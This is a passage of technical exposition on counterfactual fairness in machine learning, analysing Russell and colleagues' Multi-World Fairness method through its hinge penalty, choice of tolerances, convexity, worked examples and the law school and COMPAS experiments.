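Russell and colleagues' second measure takes account of how far a change goes beyond the tolerance. Let D be the difference between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions. The expected ε-unfairness of a predictor for that person is

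μ = E[max{0, |D| − ε} | X = x, A = a].

A change within the tolerance ε counts as zero, and a larger change counts as the amount by which it exceeds ε. The average of these values over the background variables is zero only if the change stays within ε with probability one. Russell and colleagues build their training penalty from this average.

A small μ also limits the probability of a large change, by an argument known as Markov's inequality. Choose any t above zero. Whenever the change exceeds ε + t, the excess is more than t, and at all other times it is at least zero. The average excess is therefore at least t multiplied by the probability of such a change. Dividing by t gives

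P(|D| > ε + t) ≤ μ/t.

So a predictor whose expected ε-unfairness is at most μ for everyone is (ε + t, μ/t)-approximately counterfactually fair.

For the person with X = 3, μ is about 0.0013 when ε = 0.05. With t = 0.02, the chance of a change above 0.07 is at most about 7 per cent. The true chance is about 2 per cent. The bound is loose here because it holds for every distribution with the same average.

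The bound gives no limit when t is zero, so a small μ does not guarantee a small δ at the original tolerance. Compare two predictors for the same person, again with ε = 0.05:

| Change in the prediction | Expected ε-unfairness | Smallest δ that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.052 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.25 with probability 1%, otherwise 0 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The two predictors have the same average excess, but the one that always goes slightly over the tolerance fails for any δ below 1, while the one whose prediction occasionally changes by 0.25 passes with δ = 0.01.

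δ does not limit the size of violations either. Suppose two predictors each exceed the tolerance with probability 5 per cent, one with changes of 0.06 and the other with changes of 0.9. Both satisfy the definition with δ = 0.05, but their expected ε-unfairness is 0.0005 and 0.0425 respectively, which differ by a factor of 85. Reporting only ε and δ does not reveal this difference.

### Small changes with large consequences

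A predictor that always stays within the tolerance can still produce unequal decisions. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 0.5. An applicant scores 0.48 and would have scored 0.52 if her race had been different. The difference of 0.04 is within ε = 0.05, but because of it the lender rejects her. The decision could also depend on race for anyone else whose score is within ε of the cut-off. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that is up to 10 per cent of applicants.

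The lender could apply the definition to the decision instead, recording approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The decision then either stays the same or changes by 1, so any ε below 1 requires it to stay the same. This restores the requirement of exact fairness, which is difficult to achieve in several worlds, and leaves δ as the only tolerance. Silva argues that predictions and decisions should be kept separate, since a decision about limited places also depends on the other applicants. This is reasonable, but it means that a guarantee about predictions does not cover the decision an applicant receives.

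Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested a scoring program on census records, treating an income above $50,000 as the favourable outcome. For each person, the audit set sex, race and an age indicator to the values of the advantaged group, then recalculated the score. In about 96 per cent of comparisons between a decision that changed and one that did not, the changed decision had the larger shift in score. Limiting the size of shifts would therefore probably have prevented many of the changed decisions in that dataset. But Barach points out that a small shift can still change the outcome for a candidate near the threshold. The audit used no causal model and left other features as they were, so its shifts omit any effect of race or sex on education or working hours.

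If applicants compete for a fixed number of places, ε can lose its meaning. The scores X₁ + X₂ − A and 0.1(X₁ + X₂ − A) rank students in the same order, so a university that admits the top hundred would choose the same students with either, although the largest counterfactual change is ten times smaller with the second. Multiplying the weights by a small enough positive number makes any linear score satisfy any positive ε in these worlds. ε is informative only if the prediction has to stay on a fixed scale, such as a probability of repayment or a grade, where shrinking the score usually makes predictions less accurate.

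The absolute value in the definition also discards the direction of a change. Suppose every member of one group would have scored 0.04 higher as a member of the other. The predictor satisfies the definition with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0, even though every change favours the same group. With evenly spread scores and a single cut-off, about 4 per cent of the disadvantaged group would be refused because of their group membership.

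Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, found a pattern of this kind when they gave language models identical job applications under different names. In four of their hiring tests, the spread in scores between groups was no wider than noise could explain, but the groups ranked in a consistent order. The effect was between 0.16 and 0.31 standard deviations of the noise between runs, and names suggesting white men scored lowest. A developer could catch such a pattern by limiting the average signed change in each group as well as the size of individual changes.

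### Choosing ε and δ

Russell and colleagues give no rule for choosing either number. Their method takes both as inputs, and the developer has to justify them.

One way to justify a value of ε is to decide how many applicants can acceptably be so close to the cut-off that a permitted change in score would alter their outcome. If a lender has 10,000 applicants with evenly spread scores, a tolerance of 0.05 puts up to 1,000 of them in this position, and a tolerance of 0.005 puts up to 100. The lender would have to repeat the calculation whenever the cut-off or the applicants changed.

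*Beyond Explanation* (2026) bases its tolerance on practical importance, noise and the cost of reviewing cases. It suggests a review when altering a person's file moves them by at least 15 percentile points in a ranking. With a threshold of 10 points, about 40 per cent of alterations would trigger a review, and with 20 points, about 8 per cent. It rejects any analogy with the American four-fifths rule, because that rule compares selection rates between groups, while this threshold applies to individuals. Noise alone cannot justify a tolerance. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that their measure of noise is not a fairness threshold, because a program can be wrong without varying at all.

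Another approach is to choose ε by looking at how much must be given up for fairness. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025), which concerns how to divide data into categories, suggests plotting this sacrifice against ε and choosing the point where the curve bends, at about 0.03 in one of its examples. Such a curve can reveal where fairness can be improved with little sacrifice, but it cannot establish that the remaining unfairness is acceptable to the people it affects. Developers would also end up with a looser standard on problems where fairness requires a larger sacrifice. When participants in *EARN Fairness* (2024) were asked to set thresholds, five wanted no disparity at all, while others left some room for practical limits or for accuracy.

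The developer should choose ε before seeing the results. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, require this of the tolerance in their tests for disparities between groups, and also require the harmful direction to be specified in advance. They leave the size of the tolerance to the legal, ethical or practical context. Borrowing a number from elsewhere is risky. In simulated cities, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, found that a threshold taken from another population wrongly flagged up to 21 per cent of fair systems, against a target of 5 per cent. Setting the threshold separately for each population reduced the rate to between 3.4 and 6.2 per cent. These figures do not carry over to ε, because the threshold applies to a statistical measure of disparity between comparable people. But counterfactual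 changes also depend on who is applying, so an ε borrowed from another population could be unsuitable too.

The choice of δ needs its own justification. If each of 10,000 applicants has a 5 per cent chance of a change above ε, the developer should expect about 500 such changes. Better information about the applicants might reduce that number by narrowing the distribution of U. A different causal model that attributes less of each person's record to chance might also reduce it, even if the predictor stays the same. Because δ is a probability within one causal model, it does not include the chance that the model is wrong.

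## Training a classifier with a penalty for each causal model

Multi-World Fairness trains one classifier using every causal model on the developer's list. Training normally adjusts a classifier's weights to make its predictions on past cases as accurate as possible. Russell and colleagues add a penalty for each prediction that would have changed too much, under any of the listed causal models, if the person's sensitive attribute had been different.

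### The objective

Suppose the data cover n people. Person i has features xᵢ, sensitive attribute aᵢ and recorded outcome yᵢ. A loss function ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the outcome, for example by squaring the difference. Training looks for the classifier f that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ, aᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_a′ μⱼ(f, xᵢ, aᵢ, a′).

The left-hand term is the average prediction error. In the other term, j runs over the worlds, a′ runs over the values of the sensitive attribute that person i does not have, and μⱼ measures the unfairness to that person in world j. The trade-off weight λ sets how heavily unfairness counts, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training. The penalty is summed over worlds rather than averaged, so adding worlds increases the total weight on fairness unless the developer lowers λ.

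An obvious choice for μⱼ is 1 if the prediction changes by more than the tolerance ε and 0 if it does not, which would make the penalty a count of violations. But classifiers usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. A tiny movement of the weights almost never alters a count, so a count gives gradient descent no direction to follow. For worlds in which each person has a single counterfactual version, Russell and colleagues instead use the excess over the tolerance, a function known as a hinge:

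μⱼ = max{0, |f(xᵢ, aᵢ) − f(xᵢ(A←a′), a′)| − ε},

where world j supplies the counterfactual features xᵢ(A←a′). Reducing a large change lowers this penalty even before the change comes within the tolerance.

If a person's data don't determine the background variables, the program draws several values at random from the distribution given by abduction, computes the hinge for each draw and averages the results. This average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the expected ε-unfairness. Suppose the tolerance ε is 0.05 and five draws change a prediction by 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, −0.01 and 0.03. Only 0.07 exceeds the tolerance, by 0.02, so the penalty is 0.02/5 = 0.004.

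The same draws also give an estimate of the probability that must not exceed δ, here one in five. An accurate estimate needs many draws. If the true probability is 11 per cent, an estimate from 100 draws is typically off by about 3 percentage points, too much to tell whether a person meets a limit of 10 per cent.

### The training procedure

Russell and colleagues' Algorithm 1 has four main stages.

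1. Fit each causal model. The developer chooses the variables, the arrows and the form of the equations, and the program estimates the coefficients from the data.
2. Sample counterfactuals. For every person, every world and every other value of A, the program works out the features the person would have had.
3. Train a classifier for each λ on a list of candidates. The program repeatedly picks a random batch of people and their counterfactuals, computes the gradient of the objective and updates the weights, until they settle.
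4. Choose a classifier. In deterministic worlds, the developer takes the smallest λ whose classifier satisfies the (ε, 0) condition. In the others, the developer takes the λ that corresponds to the chosen δ.

The causal models stay fixed during training, so the program can compute the counterfactuals once and reuse them. With 20,000 students, two races, three causal models and 100 draws per student in each model, there are six million counterfactuals.

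A conference reviewer thought the fitting stage required too much knowledge, because Pearl's three steps need complete equations and a distribution for the background variables. Russell and colleagues replied that candidate models could come from experts or from programs that infer causal graphs from data. The reviewer answered that such programs rarely find a unique graph, and that even a unique graph would not supply the equations.

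The smallest λ that passes is a sensible choice in the deterministic case. If a classifier minimises the whole objective and has zero penalty, any other classifier with zero penalty must have at least as large a prediction error, since one with a smaller error would have a lower objective. So if training found the minimum, the chosen classifier is the most accurate one that meets the tolerance for everyone in the data.

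Russell and colleagues suggest finding this λ by a grid or binary search. Binary search works if the target is a penalty of zero, because raising λ cannot increase the total penalty of the best classifier. It is less reliable when δ is above zero, because the target then depends on how many draws exceed the tolerance, and this number can rise while the total excess falls. Trying every value on a grid avoids the problem but takes longer. Their law school experiment uses a grid of powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10¹⁰, which requires sixteen training runs for each ε.

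Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, criticise fixed penalty weights partly because developers must train a model with each weight to learn how closely it meets the requirement. The weight itself sets only how much accuracy can be given up for a given improvement on the requirement.

Ramirez and colleagues also show that sometimes no fixed weight gives the right answer. Their example is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. If c·sin x is added to the objective, the minimum is at 0 or π/2 for every value of c. But they exempt penalties that apply only to the amount by which a limit is exceeded, and the hinge is one of these. Adding c·max{0, sin x − 0.5} gives the right answer for every c above about 1.73. Tuning the weight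 still takes effort, but the tolerance ε is at least written into the objective, where an auditor can check it.

### A worked example

For example, a student's score could be w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + w_aA + c, where X₁ is grades and X₂ is exam results. Changing A from 0 to 1 shifts (X₁, X₂) by (0.5, 1) in the strict world, (0, 1) in the grades-allowed world and (0.5, 0) in the exam-allowed world. If ordinary training gives the weights (w₁, w₂, w_a) = (0.4, 0.3, 0), this change raises the score by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5 in the strict world, 0.3 in the grades-allowed world and 0.2 in the exam-allowed world. With ε = 0.1, the hinge penalties are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.7. Every student has the same shift, so this is also the average over students.

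The program now takes one gradient step on the penalty alone. In the strict world, the change in the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of w₁ and by 1 for each unit of w₂ or w_a, so the gradient is (0.5, 1, 1). The gradients in the other two worlds are (0, 1, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1). The change exceeds the tolerance in all three worlds, so the gradients add up to (1, 2, 3). With a step size of 0.05, the program subtracts (0.05, 0.1, 0.15) from the weights.

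| Weights (w₁, w₂, w_a) | Change in strict world | Change in grades-allowed world | Change in exam-allowed world | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0), at the start | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| (0.35, 0.2, −0.15), after one step | 0.225 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| (0.4, 0.2, −0.3) | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The weight on race changes most because it affects the score in every world. After one step, only the strict world exceeds the tolerance, so only its gradient contributes to the next step. That step reduces the total penalty to 0.0125. A third step of the same size would overshoot, leaving a change of −0.15 in the grades-allowed world. Training programs often shrink the step size during training, partly to avoid overshooting.

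The weights in the last row meet the tolerance in all three worlds. The weight on grades is unchanged, and the weight on the exam falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Neither weight can be larger in any score that meets the tolerance. The changes in the strict and grades-allowed worlds differ by 0.5w₁, and both must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so w₁ cannot exceed 0.4. The same comparison between the strict and exam-allowed worlds limits w₂ to 0.2. Exact fairness in all three worlds would require both weights to be zero.

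All three changes in the last row equal the tolerance, ε. Russell and colleagues' formula for the yes-or-no penalty counts a change of exactly ε as a violation, but their definition and the hinge both allow it.

The full objective also includes prediction error, so training may produce different weights. For illustration, suppose the error grows with half the squared distance from (0.4, 0.3, 0). The best weights for several values of λ are then as follows.

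| λ | Best weights | Change in strict world | Change in grades-allowed world | Change in exam-allowed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.4, 0.3, 0) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | (0.35, 0.2, −0.1) | 0.275 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.178 | (0.31, 0.12, −0.18) | 0.1 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| 1 | (0.31, 0.12, −0.18) | 0.1 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

At λ = 0.1, two worlds meet the tolerance but the strict world does not. The smallest λ at which all the worlds meet it is about 0.178. A developer who tried only powers of ten would choose λ = 1 and get the same classifier, because the best weights stop changing once the penalty reaches zero. Russell and colleagues warn that an overly large λ causes numerical instability and reduces accuracy. In a case like this one, any loss of accuracy would come from difficulty in finding the minimum, since increasing λ further does not move it.

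*Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023) instead penalises the squared difference between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions, with no tolerance. The slope of a squared penalty approaches zero as the difference does, so the penalty has less effect on small differences. For example, minimising (w − 1)² + λw² gives w = 1/(1 + λ), which gets smaller as λ grows but never reaches zero.

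### How well the hinge replaces a count

Russell and colleagues call the hinge "the tightest convex relaxation" of the yes-or-no penalty. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. "Tightest convex relaxation" usually means the highest convex function that never rises above the original.

The claim that the hinge is the tightest convex relaxation is true only when changes in the prediction are bounded, and then only up to scale. If changes can be any size, the highest convex function below the yes-or-no penalty is zero everywhere, because a convex function that rises at all eventually exceeds 1. If changes cannot exceed some number M, the tightest relaxation is the hinge divided by M − ε, which is 0 within the tolerance and rises linearly to 1 at M. For probabilities M is 1, so with ε = 0.1 the correct function is the hinge divided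 by 0.9.

The missing factor does no harm, because multiplying λ by the same factor makes up for it. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017), which relaxes a different fairness condition, explicitly assumes that scores lie between −M and M and absorbs M into the number that sets the level of fairness.

A more important problem in practice is that the hinge is lower than the yes-or-no penalty for changes just past the tolerance. In ordinary classification, the hinge is an upper bound on the count of errors, so a low hinge loss guarantees few errors. *SLIDE* (2022) questions whether a similar guarantee holds for fairness constraints. It does not hold for Russell and colleagues' penalty, because the average excess can be tiny even when every prediction changes by more than the tolerance. Penalising |change|/ε would give a convex upper bound on the count of violations,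 but it would also penalise changes that the tolerance allows.

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, document a similar problem with measures that compare groups, where a convex substitute can be small while the real disparity is large. They replace the yes-or-no step with a smooth curve from 0 to 1. If nearly all of the curve's values are close to 0 or 1, a small disparity in those values guarantees a small disparity in decisions. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) finds that substitutes without an upper limit tend to stray further from the measure they replace. The hinge has no upper limit if the prediction is an unbounded score, so a few people with very large changes in prediction can account for most of the penalty.

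The difference between the hinge and the count of violations matters when a developer accepts some violations by choosing a δ above zero. When the penalty reaches zero, both are zero, except where a prediction changes by exactly ε.

### When training finds the best classifier

If the objective is convex, any minimum that gradient descent finds is a global minimum. Russell and colleagues state that the objective is convex for linear scores with a convex loss, which is correct for the (ε, 0) condition. But they mistakenly base this on the expected ε-unfairness being linear in the weights. In the example, doubling the weights to (0.8, 0.6, 0) raises the total penalty from 0.7 to 1.7, rather than the 1.4 a linear function would give. Reversing the signs of all the original weights leaves the penalty at 0.7, but would make a linear function negative.

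The penalty is convex for a linear score. The change in the score is linear in the weights, so its absolute value is convex. Subtracting ε, taking the larger of the result and zero, and summing over people, draws and worlds all preserve convexity. The conclusion requires only convexity. The same reasoning applies to scores that are linear in their weights but use nonlinear functions of the features, such as squares or products.

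Russell and colleagues also say that the best linear classifiers under the (ε, δ) condition can be found efficiently. This is doubtful when δ is above zero, because the set of acceptable weights may then not be convex. For example, suppose a person has two equally likely counterfactuals, one of which changes the score w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ by w₁ and the other by w₂. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, one of the two changes may exceed ε. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore both pass, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), fails because both changes exceed ε.

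Suppose that prediction error is (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)². The penalty applies equally to both weights, so they shrink together as λ rises. Both changes exceed the tolerance until λ reaches 3.6, when both weights are 0.1 and the error is 1.62. The weights (1, 0.1) would also have met the condition, with an error of 0.81, but no value of λ produces them. The probability of a violation jumps from 1 to 0 without passing through 0.5, so varying λ does not always let the developer choose δ smoothly.

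Convexity also fails when the penalty applies to probabilities from logistic regression, which passes a linear score through an S-shaped curve. Suppose a classifier has a single weight w, and a person's feature is 3 but would have been 1 with a different sensitive attribute. The predicted probability changes little when w is near zero, and also when w is very large, because both probabilities are then close to 1. With ε = 0.1, the person's predictions meet the tolerance if w is between 0 and about 0.21, or above about 2.2, but not in between. Gradient descent on the penalty lowers the weight if it starts at w = 0.5. If it starts at w = 1, it raises the weight, which makes the classifier depend more on the feature that the sensitive attribute has influenced.

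A developer could keep the problem convex by penalising changes in the linear score before the logistic curve converts it to a probability. The curve's slope is never more than 1/4, so limiting changes in the score to 0.2 would keep every change in probability below 0.05. This is stricter than necessary for people whose probabilities are near 0 or 1, where the curve is flatter.

This remedy is not available for neural networks. Their predictions are not linear in their weights, so the outcome of training can depend on the starting weights and the order of the batches. The developer can still check the finished classifier, because the check does not depend on how the weights were found. But if a network fails the check at one λ, the developer cannot tell whether a better network existed at that λ.

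### Trading one world against another

The objective adds up the penalties for all the worlds, so a smaller violation in one can offset a larger violation in another. In the student example, the weights on grades and the exam stay at 0.4 and 0.3, and only the weight on race varies.

| Weight on race | Change in strict world | Change in grades-allowed world | Change in exam-allowed world | Total penalty | Largest excess in any world |
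|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.35 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All three rows have the same total penalty, so training favours the one with the lowest prediction error. With a weight of −0.3, the whole violation is in the strict world, while with −0.4 it is in the exam-allowed world, where students with A = 1 now score too low.

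The result also depends on which worlds are on the list. If the developer includes two versions of the strict world that differ only in some detail, that world's penalty counts double. The lowest total is then at −0.4, and the violation moves to the exam-allowed world. Another reviewer noted that Russell and colleagues did not address how to weigh the different causal models. Giving every world the same λ can still weight theories unequally, because a theory listed in five versions has five times the influence on training.

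The procedure checks each world separately only when choosing the final λ. Every score in the table fails this check because it exceeds the tolerance in at least one world. A developer who looked only at the total or average penalty across the three worlds might have accepted any of them.

Several later methods also penalise the worst case during training. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) starts from a partly known causal graph, which leaves several possible sets of variables to adjust for. The penalty is a smooth approximation of the largest unfairness across these sets, because the maximum itself is not differentiable everywhere. Ma and colleagues train ten neural networks to generate counterfactuals and penalise the largest of the ten results. A penalty of this kind would favour the middle row of the table above, where the largest excess is 0.05.

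When every world meets the tolerance, the sum and the maximum are both zero, so the same classifiers pass under either penalty. The penalties differ only in how they rank classifiers that fail, which matters to a developer who stops at a small λ or accepts some violations.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend giving each requirement its own weight and letting the program adjust the weights during training. A weight rises while its requirement is violated and falls when the requirement is met by a margin. In the student example, after one gradient step, only the weight on the strict world would still be rising. For a convex problem with δ = 0, separate weights would lead to the same classifier as a single sufficiently large λ, so their main advantage there is sparing the developer a long series of training runs.

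A check on each world should also use new random draws, because a classifier may look fairer on the sampled counterfactuals it has adapted to than on others from the same world. Algorithm 1 does not specify such a check. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its work on recourse, which is advice on what a rejected applicant could change to obtain a different decision. It describes a program that searches for an action that takes little effort and works under every candidate graph, then tests the action on each graph with samples not used in the search. The definition of fairness also covers every possible file, while the training data contain only some of them, so a developer should check people outside the training data.

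### What the finished classifier needs to know

Russell and colleagues' classifier needs no background variables after training, because in Multi-World Fairness the causal models affect only the weights. Kusner and colleagues' FairLearning has to run a causal model for every new applicant. With weights (0.4, 0.2, −0.3), calculating a score requires two multiplications and, for students with A = 1, a subtraction of 0.3. This makes the classifier easy to substitute for an existing one, and users don't have to choose which causal model's background variables U to use.

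Because of the subtraction, the classifier needs each student's race as an input. In many settings, the law or a lack of data rules this out. The developer can still use A to compute counterfactuals during training and leave it out of the classifier's inputs, but in the example this requires much smaller weights on the other features. With w_a = 0, the strict world requires 0.5w₁ + w₂ to be at most 0.1 for positive weights. Keeping the earlier balance between the features gives weights of 0.1 and 0.05, a quarter of what they were.

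### Are the penalties proxies?

Kher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, argue that most regularisers (penalties added to the training objective) for counterfactual fairness are only proxies for the definition. They say researchers often compare the averages of the actual and counterfactual predictions, while the definition requires the whole distributions to be equal. For example, two normal distributions with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 2 have the same average but are different distributions. Kher and colleagues propose a penalty based on a measure of distance that is zero only if the distributions are identical.

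Russell and colleagues' hinge avoids this criticism because it compares the predictions in each draw before averaging. Suppose an applicant's actual prediction is 0.5 and the counterfactual prediction is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. A penalty on the difference between the average predictions would be zero, because both averages are 0.5. The hinge with ε = 0.1 gives 0.1, because the prediction changes by 0.2 in both cases. For Kher and colleagues' two normal distributions, the hinge with ε = 0 would be at least 0.33, however the actual and counterfactual predictions were paired. With ε = 0, the hinge enforces the stricter version of the definition, which requires equal predictions, not just equal distributions.

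The hinge is a proxy in another way, because it measures the average excess over the tolerance rather than the probability of exceeding it, which δ limits. Kher and colleagues' penalty does not solve this problem, because it has neither a tolerance nor a limit on the probability of exceeding one. In tests on simulated insurance data and real crime data, they report that it balanced accuracy and fairness better than an earlier penalty. However, they measured fairness with the same distance that their penalty minimises, which favours their method.

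Some penalties deliberately differ from the full definition. In *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization*, Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020) penalise only the direct effect of the sensitive attribute, with all other features held at their recorded values. They require the developer to first make sure that those features are fair to use. In the student example, any score that ignores race passes this test, including the one with the starting weights (0.4, 0.3, 0), even though that score changes by 0.5 in the strict world. Their view amounts to one more world, with a shift of (0, 0), which a developer who finds it plausible could add to the list.

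### Combining actual and counterfactual predictions

With a single causal model, a developer may not need a penalty at all. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, start with any predictor φ, fair or not. For a sensitive attribute with two values, a and a′, they replace each prediction with

P(A = a) φ(x, a) + P(A = a′) φ(x(A←a′), a′).

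This is an average of φ's predictions for the person and for their counterfactual version, weighted by how common each value of A is. The counterfactual version gets the same average, so the new predictor is exactly fair. Zhou and colleagues prove that if φ is the most accurate predictor possible, this average is the most accurate of all exactly fair predictors, for both squared error and the usual classification loss. The proof assumes that the background variables are independent of A and that the file determines them exactly.

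They also calculate how much exact fairness increases prediction error. For squared error, the increase is the variance of A multiplied by the average squared effect of A on the expected outcome. If half the students have A = 1 and race shifts everyone's expected outcome by 0.5, the average squared error rises by 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. A predictor that is exactly fair in several worlds is fair in each of them, so its error must rise by at least the largest increase that any one of those worlds would require alone.

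The formula does not extend directly to several worlds, because the counterfactual differs between them. For example, if φ is 0.4X₁ + 0.3X₂, the student with A = 1, grades of 1 and an exam score of 2 has a score of 1. Her counterfactual score is 0.5 in the strict world, 0.7 in the grades-allowed world and 0.8 in the exam-allowed world. If half the students have A = 1, the formula gives her 0.75, 0.85 or 0.9, depending on the world. Averaging these three results gives a score that has a weight of −1/3 on race and changes by about 0.17, −0.03 and −0.13 in the three worlds. The averaged score is therefore not exactly fair in any world, and the size of the change exceeds a tolerance of 0.1 in two of them.

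Zhou and colleagues' formula works in a single world because a person and her counterfactual are linked only to each other. With several worlds, she belongs to a chain of linked files, and exact fairness would require averaging over all of them. In the coin example, that would give everyone the same prediction. The formula also lacks the tolerance that lets Russell and colleagues' classifier remain informative.

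Zhou and colleagues bound how much using the wrong counterfactuals can change the prediction on average. If the estimated features are never more than a distance e from the true ones, and moving the features by one unit changes φ by at most L, the average change in the prediction is at most L × e. A developer can use this bound when two worlds give different counterfactuals. The strict and grades-allowed worlds differ by 0.5 in a student's counterfactual grades, and L is 0.5 for this φ, so the bound is 0.25. If the developer applies the formula in the strict world and the grades-allowed world turns out to be right, the prediction changes by 0.2. A single-world predictor may therefore be good enough when the worlds are close, but here the change is twice the tolerance. The formula also requires a counterfactual for every new applicant, whereas Russell and colleagues' method requires counterfactuals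 only during training and testing.

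## The law school and COMPAS experiments

Russell and colleagues tested Multi-World Fairness on two datasets, one about American law students and one about defendants in Florida. For each dataset they used two causal models and plotted how accuracy changed with the strictness of the fairness requirement.

### Predicting law school grades

The law school data come from the survey that Kusner and colleagues used. Russell and colleagues kept only black and white students, because the earlier work had found the largest counterfactual differences between these two groups. The variables are race (A), grades before law school (G), entrance exam score (L) and first-year average grade (Y), which the program must predict.

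| Variable | Additive-noise world | Latent-knowledge world |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier grades, G | b_G + w_G A + ε_G | Normal, with mean b_G + w_G A + k_G U |
| Exam score, L | b_L + w_L A + ε_L | Poisson, with mean exp(b_L + w_L A + k_L U) |
| First-year grade, Y | b_Y + w_Y A + ε_Y | Normal, with mean w_Y A + k_Y U |

The program estimates the numbers b, w and k from the data, separately in each world. U is the student's unobserved knowledge, and both U and the error terms ε have a standard normal distribution.

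In the additive-noise world, a student's errors stay fixed, so changing race moves everyone's grades by w_G and everyone's exam score by w_L. In the latent-knowledge world, changing race multiplies the expected exam score. If the factor were 1.2, a student with an expected score of 30 would move to 36, and one with an expected score of 40 would move to 48. Only knowledge stays fixed, so each student has many possible counterfactual exam scores. For the first student, these would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 6.

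Russell and colleagues randomly split the data, using 80 per cent to fit the causal models and the linear predictor and 20 per cent to measure the error. For each pair of ε and δ, they chose the smallest λ on their grid for which the (ε, δ) condition held for 95 per cent of individuals in both worlds. They plotted the test error, averaged over five runs, against ε for δ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and included a constant predictor and an unrestricted one trained with λ = 0 for comparison. The error rose as ε fell, and changing δ also altered the trade-off.

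δ matters only in the latent-knowledge world. Suppose a predictor adds 0.02 to the first-year grade for each exam point, and its weight on race offsets the average change for the student whose expected score moves from 30 to 36. Her counterfactual score varies by chance, so even if her recorded score is 30 and her knowledge is known, her prediction changes by more than 0.1 with a probability of about 36 per cent. With ε = 0.1, her prediction meets the condition at δ = 0.5 but not at δ = 0.3. To meet it at δ = 0.3, training has to reduce the weight on the exam, even though race no longer affects her prediction on average.

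### How much accuracy there was to lose

The paper reports its results as curves, not in a table. The single-model errors from Kusner and colleagues give a rough idea of scale, although their predictors treated both sex and race as protected attributes. In a Cambridge master's thesis, *Fairness in Machine Learning with Causal Reasoning*, Ball (2018) repeated the analysis and obtained almost the same errors.

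| Predictor | Error in Kusner and colleagues | Error in Ball |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 | 0.870 |
| All features except race and sex | 0.894 | 0.891 |
| Fair in the latent-knowledge world | 0.929 | 0.930 |
| Fair in the additive-noise world | 0.918 | 0.917 |

These small differences matter because even the unrestricted predictor explains little of the variation in grades. Duong, Li and Xu (2023), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model*, report that a linear predictor with all features has an error of 0.870 and explains 12 per cent of the variance. A constant prediction would therefore have an error of about 0.93, so an increase from 0.87 to 0.90 loses half of the predictor's improvement over a constant. If grades vary as much in Kusner and colleagues' test data, their fair predictor based on latent knowledge was hardly better than a constant.

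Some of that loss may be avoidable. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) applied the latent-knowledge model to black and white students and found an error of 1.086 for a predictor that uses only inferred knowledge. The paper's own method, which adjusts the predictions of an ordinary model after training, had an error of 1.054. Another method had nearly the same error, 1.052, but about ten times the unfairness on the paper's measure.

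### How far apart the law school worlds are

The two law school worlds contain the same causal paths from race and treat the same paths as fair. They differ in how they divide grades and exam scores into knowledge and chance. Both must also reproduce the same gaps between the average results of black and white students, so the average counterfactual shift should be similar in both.

Ball ran a test showing that the choice between them makes little difference. He simulated students from a fitted additive-noise world, with equal numbers of black and white students and of men and women. He then built a fair predictor using the latent-knowledge world, which was the wrong one for these data. To measure unfairness, he changed the sensitive attribute and divided the total change in people's predictions by the total change in their actual outcomes. A score of 0 means the predictions don't change,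 and a score of 1 means they change as much as the outcomes.

The predictor built with the wrong world scored 0.013, compared with 0.005 for one built with the right world. A predictor that used all features scored 1.007, and one that left out race and sex scored 0.839. A developer who picked the wrong law school world would therefore have lost almost no fairness by this measure. The experiment shows that one predictor can meet the tolerance in two similar worlds, but it only weakly tests whether the method can reconcile conflicting ones.

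### Predicting reoffending in Broward County

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica published data on people in Broward County, Florida, scored by the program. Russell and colleagues again kept only black and white individuals. For each person, the data include race (A), age (E), the numbers of juvenile felonies (JF) and misdemeanours (JM), the type of crime (T), the number of prior offences (P), the COMPAS score (C) and whether the person reoffended (Y).

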